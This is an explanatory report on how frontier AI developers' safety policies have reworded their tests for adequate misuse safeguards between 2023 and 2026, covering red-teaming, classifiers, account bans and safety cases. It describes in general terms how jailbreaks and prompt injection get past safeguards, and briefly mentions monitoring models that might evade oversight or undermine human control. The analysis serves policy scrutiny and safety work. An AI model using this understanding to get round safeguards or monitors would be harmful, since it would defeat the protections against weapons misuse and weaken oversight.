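# How AI developers' safety policies have reworded the test for adequate safeguards, 2023–2026

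## What a safeguard adequacy test is

A frontier AI safety policy sets out how a company that builds the most capable AI models will check them for dangerous abilities, and what protections it will add if it finds any. The policies cover severe harms, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to writing one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had written one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research group that had proposed such policies in 2023.

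Nine of those twelve policies are based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company must provide stronger protection, for example the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a company may proceed with a model below the threshold, and may also proceed with one above it if adequate safety measures are in place. The adequacy test is the clause in which a company states when its safeguards are good enough to proceed. Companies have reworded that clause repeatedly since 2023, sometimes in ways that look minor.

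### Safeguards and how they fail

A safeguard, which many of the policies call a "mitigation", is a measure that lowers the risk from a model. Deployment safeguards apply to the model in use. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. They monitor accounts and ban users who repeatedly make dangerous requests.

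Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it answers, against theft and tampering. Deployment safeguards depend on this security, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifier or the bans, and can train it to stop refusing requests. This retraining may take little work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research on models whose weights anyone can download, in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid techniques meant to resist such retraining.

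A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak works for most questions in a domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a universal jailbreak lets an attacker convert any question into one that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would give. Developers have not found a way to rule jailbreaks out. Prompt injection attacks use specially built inputs to get around safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report, using developers' own figures, that attackers given ten tries still succeed about half the time with these attacks, despite some improvement.

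Developers layer safeguards, which is called defence in depth. The usual analogy is a stack of Swiss cheese slices whose holes seldom line up. The classifier may still block a user who gets past the refusal training, and a user who gets past the classifier may lose their account a day later. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for all the safeguards.

Layering safeguards is sensible engineering, but it makes adequacy harder to determine because a flaw in one layer doesn't show that the whole system has failed. A company can respond to almost any breach by pointing to the next layer, and sometimes that response will be correct.

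### The six parts of a clause

Here is an invented adequacy test, short enough to take apart:

> The company will release the model only if outside experts, given 200 hours to get past its classifier, obtain usable answers to no more than one of ten weapons questions. The testing firm publishes the result, and the head of safety confirms it. If the experts obtain more than one usable answer, the company will not release the model until it passes a retest.

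The clause settles six things, and a change to any one of them changes the promise.

| Part | In the invented clause | A changed wording | What the company then promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which safeguard | The classifier | "Our safeguards, taken together" | A broken classifier no longer blocks release if bans or refusals make up for it |
| Against which attacker | Outside experts with 200 hours | "Ordinary users" | Nothing about skilled or patient attackers |
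| What result | Usable answers to at most one question in ten | "A low rate of harmful answers" | A rate that the company can settle after it has seen the results |
| On what evidence | The testing firm's published result | "Our internal assessment" | A finding that outsiders cannot check |
| Who decides | The head of safety, who can only confirm the result | "The chief executive, having considered the result" | A decision that may go against the result |
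| What follows from failure | Release waits for a successful retest | "We will review our safeguards" | A review, during which release may go ahead |

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance for developers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers many of the same points in five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The invented clause doesn't require reassessment, so a company could satisfy it on the day of release and then do nothing when a new jailbreak appeared a week later.

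Developers' policies differ widely on which attacker safeguards must stop. G42, an Emirati technology group, has four levels of deployment safeguards. At the second level, even "a determined actor" should not be able to get weapons advice reliably, while at the fourth, the safeguards should withstand concerted attempts supported by state programmes. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A classifier that stops this novice could easily fail against a state-backed attacker.

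Most companies are vague about the result their safeguards must achieve. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve policies against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They checked whether each policy matched a threshold for the danger with a threshold for how well the safeguards must work, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. No company scored above 10% on numerical thresholds for deployment safeguards. They conclude that no company sets a measurable one, which seems slightly too harsh, since xAI sets a ceiling of one answer in twenty on restricted questions. Without such a number, it is hard to tell from a test result whether safeguards are adequate. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses the problem of choosing what to measure and what value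 is good enough.

The evidence usually comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. A policy can promise that the company will conduct red-teaming or that the safeguards will withstand it, and the wording of the two promises can differ by only a few words. A company that promises to "conduct red-teaming before release" keeps its promise by running the test, even if the testers easily get past the classifier. It has to hold the model back only if it has also promised that the testers will fail, or will fail to some stated degree.

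The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the risk may still be high when a red team finds nothing, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. Results also depend on the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available. A company could therefore make its test easier to pass without changing its policy, by hiring fewer testers or giving them less time.

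The company itself nearly always decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, and Stelling and colleagues often could not tell from the policies who had the final word or a veto. Policies also vary in how firmly they commit the company to act if safeguards are inadequate. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to steps as serious as a pause.

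### Outcome tests, holistic judgements and delegated determinations

Adequacy tests come in three kinds. A company meets an outcome test only if it observes a stated result, such as red-teamers failing. The invented clause above is an outcome test. Under a holistic judgement, the company may proceed if its decision-maker finds the overall residual risk acceptable, and no single result is necessary. Under a delegated determination, a later report and the people who approve it determine whether the safeguards are adequate. Readers of the policy learn who will decide and in which document, but must wait for that document to learn what counted as enough.

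Some clauses are hard to classify. Naver, the South Korean internet company, will deploy a system only if its safeguards "have proven effective in mitigating risks". This is probably closer to a holistic judgement than to the outcome test it resembles, because the clause doesn't specify what result would prove effectiveness, or to whom.

The report in a delegated determination is often a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reasonable argument for this approach, made in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), is that very specific commitments may suit future systems badly, since developers understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing fast. A company whose policy names a particular filter, for example, might have to keep using it after a better one appears. But Stelling and colleagues object that when companies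 put off the specifics, outsiders cannot assess the planned protections before the risk arrives.

The argument for flexibility seems stronger for the choice of safeguards than for the result they must achieve. A company can leave its methods open and still commit to a result, for instance that skilled testers fail to bypass whatever filter is in use that year. Measures of success also go out of date, but more slowly than filters do.

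One clause can combine all three kinds, and its wording determines whether passing the test is a condition of release or only something the decision-maker considers. In one invented example, a safety board approves release "if testers have failed to break the safeguards and the board finds the remaining risk acceptable". The board can reject a model that passed the test, but it cannot approve one that failed. In a second invented example, the board approves release "if it finds the remaining risk acceptable in light of a report on the testing". This wording includes testing, overall risk and a report, but the board may approve a model even if testers broke its safeguards.

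Under its policy, Amazon evaluates a model again with its safeguards in place and will not deploy it if the safeguards are "unable to appropriately mitigate the risks". The policy gives preventing reliable elicitation by malicious actors as an example of appropriate mitigation. The commitment not to deploy is firm, but because this result is only an example, Amazon could argue that it had mitigated the risk in some other way.

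### The test case

The following release is invented, and it is the test case for the policy wordings of the different companies.

A company finds that its new model has crossed the biological-weapons threshold in its policy. The named safeguard is a classifier. Before release, outside testers find one jailbreak that gets past the classifier and yields usable answers to 7 of 10 test questions. Through monitoring, the company bans most accounts within 48 hours of their trying the jailbreak. In its report, the company calls the residual risk acceptable. Can it deploy the model without breaking its policy?

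The company's report need not be a whitewash. Clymer and colleagues, some of them at the AI Security Institute, worked through a hypothetical release with much the same ingredients: classifiers, account bans, a red team and a set of harmful requests. They measure how long it takes each red-teamer to get the requests answered, and they add time for every ban. Then they ask how many attackers would put up with the delay. For any one scenario the expected yearly harm is

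R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after an attacker has spent time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend. The risk that the model adds is R with the safeguarded model on the market minus R without it.

The formula counts safeguards as the time they add to an attack. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an attacker needs 60 answers and can use three a day. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If failed jailbreaks and bans add another 100 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success on day 120, and many attackers would have given up by then. The estimated risk can therefore be low even when a jailbreak works, as long as using it is slow enough.

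Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak after release. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, which would leave time for a developer who had committed to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within one month. They describe the simulation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they acknowledge that the approach works poorly when an attacker can do great harm with only a few requests. This limitation applies to the test case, because a ban after 48 hours comes too late if an attacker needs only ten good answers.

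Whether a release is dangerous is a separate question from whether it breaks the company's policy, because a company can follow a weak policy and still release something dangerous, or break a strict one without doing harm. A breach matters in its own right, if only because it can now lead to a fine under Californian law.

Under the invented outcome test, the answer is no, because seven is more than one, and the bans and the report don't change that. If the clause instead required testers to find no universal jailbreak, the result would be open to dispute, since 7 of 10 is most of the questions but falls short of the strict definition. A company that had promised only to perform red-teaming has already done so. Under a holistic judgement, the company may deploy if the person in charge actually finds the risk acceptable, and under a delegated determination, it may deploy once the right people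 have approved the report.

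## 2023: the first policies of Anthropic and OpenAI ask for a test result

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, adopted a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18. Both companies made the release of a dangerous model depend on a test result. Anthropic required that expert red-teamers try and fail to get past the model's safeguards, while OpenAI required that the model score "medium" or lower on a four-level risk scale when tested with its safeguards on. Neither test had a numerical threshold, so applying either one takes some interpretation.

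### Anthropic requires the red team to fail

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels used for laboratories. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model belonged at ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already make possible. A model also belonged at ASL-3 if it showed early signs that it could replicate itself without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

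Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to tighten the security around its weights. Before deploying one, it had to meet a list of measures, the first of which is "Successfully pass red-teaming". A deployment passes if world-class experts, working with prompt engineers, attack it thoroughly and "fail to elicit" information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. The policy lists sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail and frequency as relevant to judging the information. The tests must cover at least cyberattacks and the most extreme chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

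Anthropic expected the work to take "at least many dozens of hours" per topic area, and it wanted specialists in these threats rather than students or people with general expertise. It also said that it might run controlled experiments in which people about as skilled as real attackers would try a task, some with the model and some without, and Anthropic would compare their success. Such a trial would pick up something that a red team can miss. Experts can tell a sound protocol from a subtly wrong one and novices often can't, so experts may overestimate or underestimate how much the model's answers would help a novice. But Anthropic could have passed its own test without running any of these trials.

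To explain why this commitment is unusual, Anthropic wrote in the policy that higher safety levels may require "demonstrated inability to elicit catastrophic risks during red-teaming" rather than "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". It drew the same contrast when it announced the policy, so it almost certainly saw itself as promising a test result and not just a test. Anthropic also undertook to delay deployment if it could not comply, and to manage its finances so that it could afford the delay.

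The red-teaming test is worded almost the same as the test for whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached ASL-3 by looking for help that significantly enables catastrophic misuse. It disregards refusals in this test, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly train them away for under 1% of the original training cost. To decide whether the safeguards are adequate, it looks for the same sort of help with refusal training and misuse detection in place. Safeguards pass if an ASL-3 model protected by them is about as little help to a bioterrorist as an ASL-2 model.

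This test does not require any particular safeguard to work, because the experts attack "the deployment" as a whole. A classifier can miss many attacks without changing the result, as long as the model refuses the harmful requests that get through. But Anthropic could not release the model if the safeguards as a whole failed.

Anthropic also required red-teaming of every form of access it offered, so that a company could not pass the test on its chat product and then sell another form of access that nobody had attacked. If customers could fine-tune the model or download its weights, the testers could too, and the model passed only if they still found "no practically important catastrophic misuse". Anthropic conceded that an ASL-3 model might never pass under those conditions. In practice, the rule comes close to a ban on publishing the weights of such a model.

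### The other ASL-3 deployment measures

Most of the remaining items on the list call for actions without specifying a result. Anthropic would run classifiers or similar tools to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse, and would keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days in case of an emergency. The same minimum applies to logs of use by its own staff, which Anthropic would monitor for harmful use and for attempts by the model to take unexpected actions in the real world. It would tell other AI companies about vulnerabilities. In limited cases, it could give vetted users access to dangerous capabilities that they need for legitimate work, such as cancer research.

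The rule on patching comes closest to giving a number. On learning of a jailbreak that enables catastrophic harm, Anthropic would fix it promptly, "e.g. 50% of the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur". The attacker in the earlier example needs 20 days to collect enough answers once past the safeguards. Anthropic has ten days if the harm "occurs" at that point, but six months if it occurs when the attacker has built and used a weapon, which might take a year. The 50% is also only an example. Still, unlike the invented clause in the previous section, the rule requires the company to act when someone finds a new jailbreak after release.

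Anthropic didn't specify who would judge whether the red team had failed. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would make sure the company kept its commitments and report each quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company. Anthropic would share evaluation results with outsiders after releasing a model, "where possible". It mentioned external audits only in its early guesses about ASL-4.

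### How much "significantly" leaves open

Anthropic stated its test several times in 2023, and the versions differ in strictness.

| Where Anthropic stated the test | What bars release |
|---|---|
| List of ASL-3 deployment measures | Information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse" |
| Rule on other forms of access | Any "practically important catastrophic misuse" |
| Summary of the main commitments | Any "risk of catastrophe" |
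| Announcement of the policy | "any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk" |

Taken literally, the summary sets a standard that hardly any dangerous model could meet, since a determined attacker will nearly always have some chance of success. It seems to be shorthand for the detailed commitment in the list, but someone who read only the summary would think the promise was firmer than it was.

The list depends on the word "significantly", which Anthropic did not define. In an appendix on the matching capability test, the company called this kind of help "challenging to measure" and acknowledged disagreement at every level, including over "what increase in risk is meaningful". For example, the experts might extract a correct protocol with one hard step missing. Whether that significantly enables an attack depends on who is attacking and how hard the missing step is to find elsewhere, so two honest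 biologists could easily disagree.

*Responsible Scaling* (2024), a review by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, praised Anthropic's policy for setting targets for reducing risk rather than listing procedures. It also found the ASL-3 threshold, a "significant" increase in the risk of misuse, too vague for anyone to verify. The reviewers suggested following industries that set numerical limits on the risk of disaster. For accidents that kill a thousand people or more, the maximum probability regulators tolerate ranges from one in 10,000 a year down to one in ten billion. They tentatively proposed a figure in that range for ASL-4 and one a hundred times lower for ASL-3, which would be at most one in a million a year, measured before any safeguards.

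A number like that might make the definition of a dangerous model more precise. It would help much less with the red-teaming test, because experts can't distinguish a yearly risk of one in a million from one in ten thousand, however many hours they spend testing. A cruder figure, such as the share of weapons questions on which the testers get a usable answer, would have been easier to check.

Anthropic had an excuse for the vagueness in 2023 because it was still preparing the ASL-3 measures, as *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out. Anthropic wrote that it would refine the red-teaming method and that it "expected" the work to take dozens of hours, so it could probably have cut the hours without amending the policy. Before changing the test itself, it had to consult the Trust, get its board's approval and update the public document.

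The policy was stricter than it needed to be in leaving other companies' models out of the baseline for judging how much danger a model adds. Anthropic explained in a footnote that other companies' risks don't make its own acceptable. This meant it couldn't argue that its model adds little danger because a competitor's model already gives the same answers. Anthropic later became less willing to act alone. By 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it was arguing that some of its old commitments only make sense if other companies match them.

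### OpenAI scores the model twice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. Each has four levels. These are the levels for weapons, with what OpenAI could do with a model that still scored at that level once its safeguards were in place:

| Level | What the model does for a weapons-maker | What OpenAI may do |
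|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps about as much as textbooks and search engines | Deploy it and develop it further |
| Medium | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Deploy it and develop it further |
| High | Lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or lets anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a threat | Develop it further, but not deploy it |
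| Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone at all create a known one, or carries out the whole process itself when connected to the right tools | Neither, apart from work that makes it safer |

OpenAI scores each model before and after "mitigation", looking for the worst known case both times. For the first score, evaluators test the model without safeguards, including versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. For the second, they run the same evaluations with the safeguards on. A bad score in any one category is enough to block release.

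OpenAI uses the score before mitigation to decide how tightly to guard the weights, and the score after mitigation to decide whether it may deploy the model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, explains why a company needs both. The company has to test the model with safeguards to learn whether they work, and without them to learn how much is at stake if they fail.

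The limit on development still allowed OpenAI to keep training a model with "critical" abilities if safeguards lowered its score to "high" and OpenAI had dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless told to. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi objected strongly, arguing that a company can't count its safeguards while it is still training the model, unless they work continuously, because the training itself may not be safe. He wanted OpenAI to stop before a model had critical abilities, as soon as further training might produce them.

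OpenAI's wording of the deployment rule varies slightly. It states that "only" models scoring medium or below "can be deployed", but a few pages earlier it says it is "aiming to keep" the risk at that level. Elsewhere it says it will wait until there are "reasonably mitigations in place", apparently a slip for "reasonable" or "reasonably good" ones. The unqualified version appears twice and is the one OpenAI repeated in its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025), so it is fair to hold the company to it.

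### Who sets the score

OpenAI's Preparedness team designs and runs the evaluations and keeps the scorecard. It reports to a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership. The group's chair sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the decision. The board can reverse it. Changes to the scorecard follow the same route, so the chief executive decides both what a score is and how to respond to it. OpenAI states explicitly that leadership can decide without the advisory group.

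thezvi noticed that nobody below the board can block a release. He would have required the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board all to agree before a risky deployment. His comparison was with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against the launch but had no veto.

OpenAI did provide for independent auditors, who would reproduce the evaluations or review the methods as often as the advisory group specified, or whenever the leadership or board asked. In OpenAI's example of a model that scores "high" for persuasion, an audit confirms before release that safeguards have lowered the score to "medium", "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

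### Whether a score counts as a test result

OpenAI presented its framework as a move towards measurement. "We really need to have science," its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, told Axios in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, praised the company for being relatively concrete about what would make it pause and for its examples of evaluations.

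The deployment rule takes the form of an outcome test. The model needs a stated result, "medium", and OpenAI's opinion that the remaining risk is tolerable doesn't substitute for it. But "medium" is itself a judgment about what evaluators observe. They might find that biology students with the model wrote better instructions than students with only a search engine, and someone then decides which level that corresponds to. OpenAI illustrated this step with a sample scorecard whose percentages are mostly placeholders such as "X%" and "Y%". It described the levels as "speculative" and subject to revision, and did not promise to fix the cut-offs before seeing the results.

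Even a good evaluation of a model's dangerous abilities can mislead when a company reuses it to test safeguards. A model that refuses every question gets no answers right and scores "low", even if the first jailbreak would defeat its refusals. The phrase "worst known case" was the only part of OpenAI's policy that required the company to attack the safeguards before running the evaluation. The policy didn't specify who would attack them or for how long. Anthropic's clause was clearly better on this point because it specified world-class experts and dozens of hours.

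thezvi found a similar weakness in the sample scorecard, where safeguards reduce a model's political persuasiveness to that of a low-quality article. If they work by making the model refuse political requests, he argued, the model is as persuasive as ever about everything else. He suggested testing it on harmless persuasion, for example getting people to drink more water, which no refusal would block. He was also uneasy about models that only just qualify. On a scale where 2 is medium and 3 is high, he could accept safeguards that brought a model down to a solid 2.0, but not a 2.9 reached by adjusting the model until it passed OpenAI's own metrics.

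The score still means something. Somebody has to design the evaluations, and in 2023 few people outside the AI companies could have done it. OpenAI also published its definitions of the levels, so a critic with evidence that first-year biology students could make a weapon with the released model could have shown that a "medium" score was wrong. But OpenAI would have held most of that evidence.

### The test case under both policies

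In the test case, a jailbreak yields usable answers to 7 of 10 weapons questions. Most bans follow within 48 hours, and the company calls the residual risk acceptable in its report.

Releasing this model would almost certainly break version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy. The red team was supposed to get nothing from the model that would significantly help someone build a weapon, but it got most of the answers. The report doesn't change this, because Anthropic did not make release depend on anyone's view of the residual risk.

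The company could still argue that the seven answers don't "significantly" enable an attack, and it might be right if the three missing ones are the hard steps. It could also cite the bans, because Anthropic's testers attack the model under realistic conditions, with misuse detection running. A ban would support the company's case if it cut the testers off before they learned much, but a ban two days later wouldn't if they had all seven answers by the first afternoon.

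An honest company would patch the jailbreak and repeat the test. A less honest one might dismiss the first testers as not "world-class" and hire a second team, hoping it would miss the jailbreak. Anthropic did not expressly require anyone to tell the second team about the jailbreak, though it would be hard to call a test thorough if the testers weren't told.

The answer under OpenAI's beta framework is less certain. The model scores at least "high" without safeguards and must score no higher than "medium" with them to be released. "Acceptable" is not a score, so the report alone wouldn't be enough. Since OpenAI promised to test the worst case it knows of, it would have to run its evaluations with the jailbreak. The score would then depend on what the seven answers enable people to do. If they let someone with an introductory biology course make a weapon, the score is "high" and the model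 can't be released. If they only help people who are already experts, "medium" is defensible.

It is harder to tell how the bans count under OpenAI's framework than under Anthropic's policy. OpenAI counted a broad range of measures as mitigations, including some outside the model, such as limiting access to trusted users. But it set the score by running evaluations on the model, and an evaluation that takes an afternoon won't reflect a ban imposed two days later. OpenAI could argue that the bans justify a lower score, and nothing in the framework clearly forbids this.

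OpenAI mentioned restricting deployment to trusted parties as a potentially effective mitigation, so it could perhaps have offered the test-case model to a few vetted laboratories. Anthropic allowed a similarly narrow release under close oversight.

Neither company seems to have had to apply its rule to a case like this one. Anthropic made its red-teaming test one of seven criteria in October 2024, before it had applied the ASL-3 measures to any model. OpenAI replaced its limit in April 2025 with a requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It wrote in the new version of its *Preparedness Framework* that it was concentrating on safeguards for "future models more capable than those we have today".

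## 2024 to 2026: Google DeepMind replaces a robustness target with an approved safety case

Google DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. The company described a rule much like Anthropic's and OpenAI's: it would deploy a dangerous model only after the safeguards had met a target. It never committed to applying that rule to any particular danger. In February 2025 it dropped the target, and since then it has required a safety case approved by people inside Google before release.

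### The robustness target in version 1.0

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 1.0, a model reached one of the two biological levels if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Google DeepMind (2024) also described four levels of deployment safeguards for its models:

| Level | Safeguards | What the company must show before deployment |
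|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safety training and filters against general misuse | Nothing specific |
| 1 | The usual industry safeguards, aimed at the dangerous capability, with periodic red-teaming | No stated result |
| 2 | Similar safeguards to Level 1, checked by a red team before release, and some protection against misuse by staff | The safeguards meet a robustness target |
| 3 | Measures that prevent access to the capability altogether | High confidence that nobody can get at it |

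Level 2 is an outcome test. The company writes a safety case that covers how dangerous the capability is and where people will use the model, and derives the robustness target from that case. It deploys the model "only after" the safeguards have demonstrably met the target. The company could choose an easy target, but it would have to do so before it saw the results. Anthropic's red-teaming test lacked this protection, because Anthropic could decide what "significantly" meant after seeing the results.

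Google DeepMind gave no example of a target. It wanted to keep the number of incidents below a "prespecified amount", but the red team tests before release and incidents happen after it. The testers would have to measure something else, perhaps the share of attacks that succeed, and someone would have to estimate the yearly number of incidents from that. Level 3 was further from practical use because the company described the technical options for it as an open research problem.

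The company called all these options "illustrative" and left matching levels to capabilities for a future version, so a reader couldn't tell whether a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons needed Level 1 or Level 2. Google DeepMind made a firmer promise about what it would do if a model neared a critical level before safeguards "at appropriate levels" were ready. It would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps to ensure that the model wasn't deployed without appropriate safeguards. But because the company hadn't said which levels were appropriate, it could have kept this promise with only Level 1 safeguards.

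### Version 2.0 makes approval the condition

By early 2025, Google DeepMind was using the first version to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0. On February 4, 2025, it published version 2.0, in which Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each capability but abandoned the deployment levels. Every model that reached a critical level for misuse would now go through the same procedure:

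1. Staff develop safeguards, assess how robust they are, and write a safety case.
2. The "appropriate corporate governance body" decides whether the safety case is adequate. The model becomes generally available only if it is.
3. After release, staff update the safety case through red-teaming and new analysis of the threats, and may change the safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that accompanied the new version, defined a safety case as "an assessable argument" that severe risks "have been minimised to an acceptable level". The post called the new procedure more rigorous, which was true for some models. Under version 1.0, Google DeepMind could release a Level 1 model with ordinary safeguards and occasional red-teaming, without a safety case. From version 2.0 on, every model past a misuse threshold needed one.

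But models no longer had to meet a target. At Level 2, the safety case had determined how strong the safeguards needed to be, and a red team had then tested whether they were that strong. In version 2.0, the safety case had to establish both the required strength and whether the safeguards met it.

Red-teaming became a less prominent part of the checks before release. The company promised "assurance evaluations" at that stage, which probably include some attacks on the safeguards, but it named red-teaming only for the review after release. It also softened its wording on putting models on hold. In 2024 it said it "would" put a model on hold or take other steps, while in version 2.0 it said its response "may involve" a hold. The later versions still require approval before release, but they don't mention putting a model on hold.

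Version 2.0 came closest to an outcome test in how it dealt with a different danger, a model deliberately undermining human control. Google DeepMind expected to monitor such a model's reasoning automatically and have red-teamers test the monitor. Once the monitor could no longer pass those tests, the model would count as having reached a higher critical level, for which the company had no safeguard yet. By version 3.0 this whole part of the framework was "illustrative only", and version 3.1 removed the higher level.

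### What makes a risk "acceptable"

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 22, 2025) added a definition of an adequate safety case, which version 2.0 lacked. It deems deployment safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced "the increase in likelihood of severe harm" to "an acceptable level", but it leaves "acceptable" as undefined as "adequate" had been. The company's summary of its criteria is close to circular, since safeguards must bring the risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk", and one way to judge this is whether they have made the risk acceptable.

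The definition does at least identify the quantity that matters, which is how much more likely harm becomes. Google DeepMind also lists what a safety case for misuse "could" take into account:

- how well the safeguards work
- how likely misuse is, how bad it would be, and how likely people are to get round the safeguards
- how widely the company will release the model
- what other companies' models can do, and how well protected they are
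- how often people have attempted this kind of misuse before

None of these is compulsory or has a pass mark. Red-teaming and automated evaluations are examples of the testing the company might do.

The item about other companies makes the biggest difference. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to add much risk if a competitor's model has reached the same critical level and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic had ruled out this argument in 2023. The argument has some merit, because a would-be attacker who can get an answer from one chatbot gains little from a second. But if every company used it, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

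The framework also allows two different baselines. Google DeepMind decides whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with a world that has no generative AI, but when it decides whether the safeguards are adequate, it can compare the model with what competitors already offer. An unacceptable model could therefore become acceptable, with no change to the model or its safeguards, because another company released a less safe one.

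The company says it expects this to involve "some level of subjective analysis". It wants staff to assess safeguards "holistically" and in proportion to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". In the terms used for the other policies, the rule is a delegated determination made by holistic judgement.

### Changes in version 3.1

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) tightened the criteria slightly. In version 3.0, the company would accept the risk from a dangerous model "if, for example," it met the criteria listed, which left room for other grounds. Version 3.1 removed "for example". It also changed its illustration of good evidence. In 2025, this was a test suggesting that safeguards had made the risk "substantially lower" than it would be without them, a standard that a mediocre filter might meet. Now it is a test suggesting that attackers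 are unlikely to get round the safeguards, which is a much better standard, though still only an example.

| | 1.0, at Level 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must find | Safeguards meet a preset target | Safety case is "adequate" | Added likelihood of severe harm is "acceptable" | Added likelihood of harm is "acceptable" |
| Red-teaming before release | Required | Not named | An example of testing | An example of testing |
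| Releases that need approval | No approval step described | General availability | All external releases, and large internal ones for AI-research capabilities | All external releases, and high-risk internal ones for AI-research and loss-of-control capabilities |
| Safety case after release | No update described | Staff "will" update it | Staff "may" update it | Staff "may" update it |

The rules on internal use cover models that could greatly speed up AI research. A company could run thousands of copies of such a model on its own research without ever selling it, so in version 3.0 Google DeepMind required an approved safety case before "large scale" internal deployment as well as before external release. Version 3.1 changed "large scale" to "high-risk", meaning uses that could enable a severe threat, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research. Even a small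 team using the model for this work now needs an approved safety case, but thousands of employees using it to summarise meetings probably don't. The deployment criteria do not apply to further development of the model, for which OpenAI has proposed safety cases.

Version 3.1 also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels, which are below the critical levels and concern harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that they will undermine human control. A model that reaches a tracked level needs a residual risk assessment and an approval, but not a safety case.

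In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member at the research organisation GovAI welcomed the tracked levels because they make the company act earlier, but pointed out that Google DeepMind doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. That difference determines whether a model that helps with weapons requires a safety case.

The company may also reassess updated models less often. Under version 3.0, an updated model needed a new risk assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1, it needs one only if the company also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The company therefore has to make a judgment about the old safety case before deciding whether to reassess it.

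### What outsiders can see: Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on September 30, 2026. Google wrote in the accompanying safety report that it "cannot rule out" that, without safeguards, the model was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had put safeguards in place "to ensure our model remains safe to use". Version 3.1 requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical level, but Google's wording leaves it unclear whether Argon had reached one.

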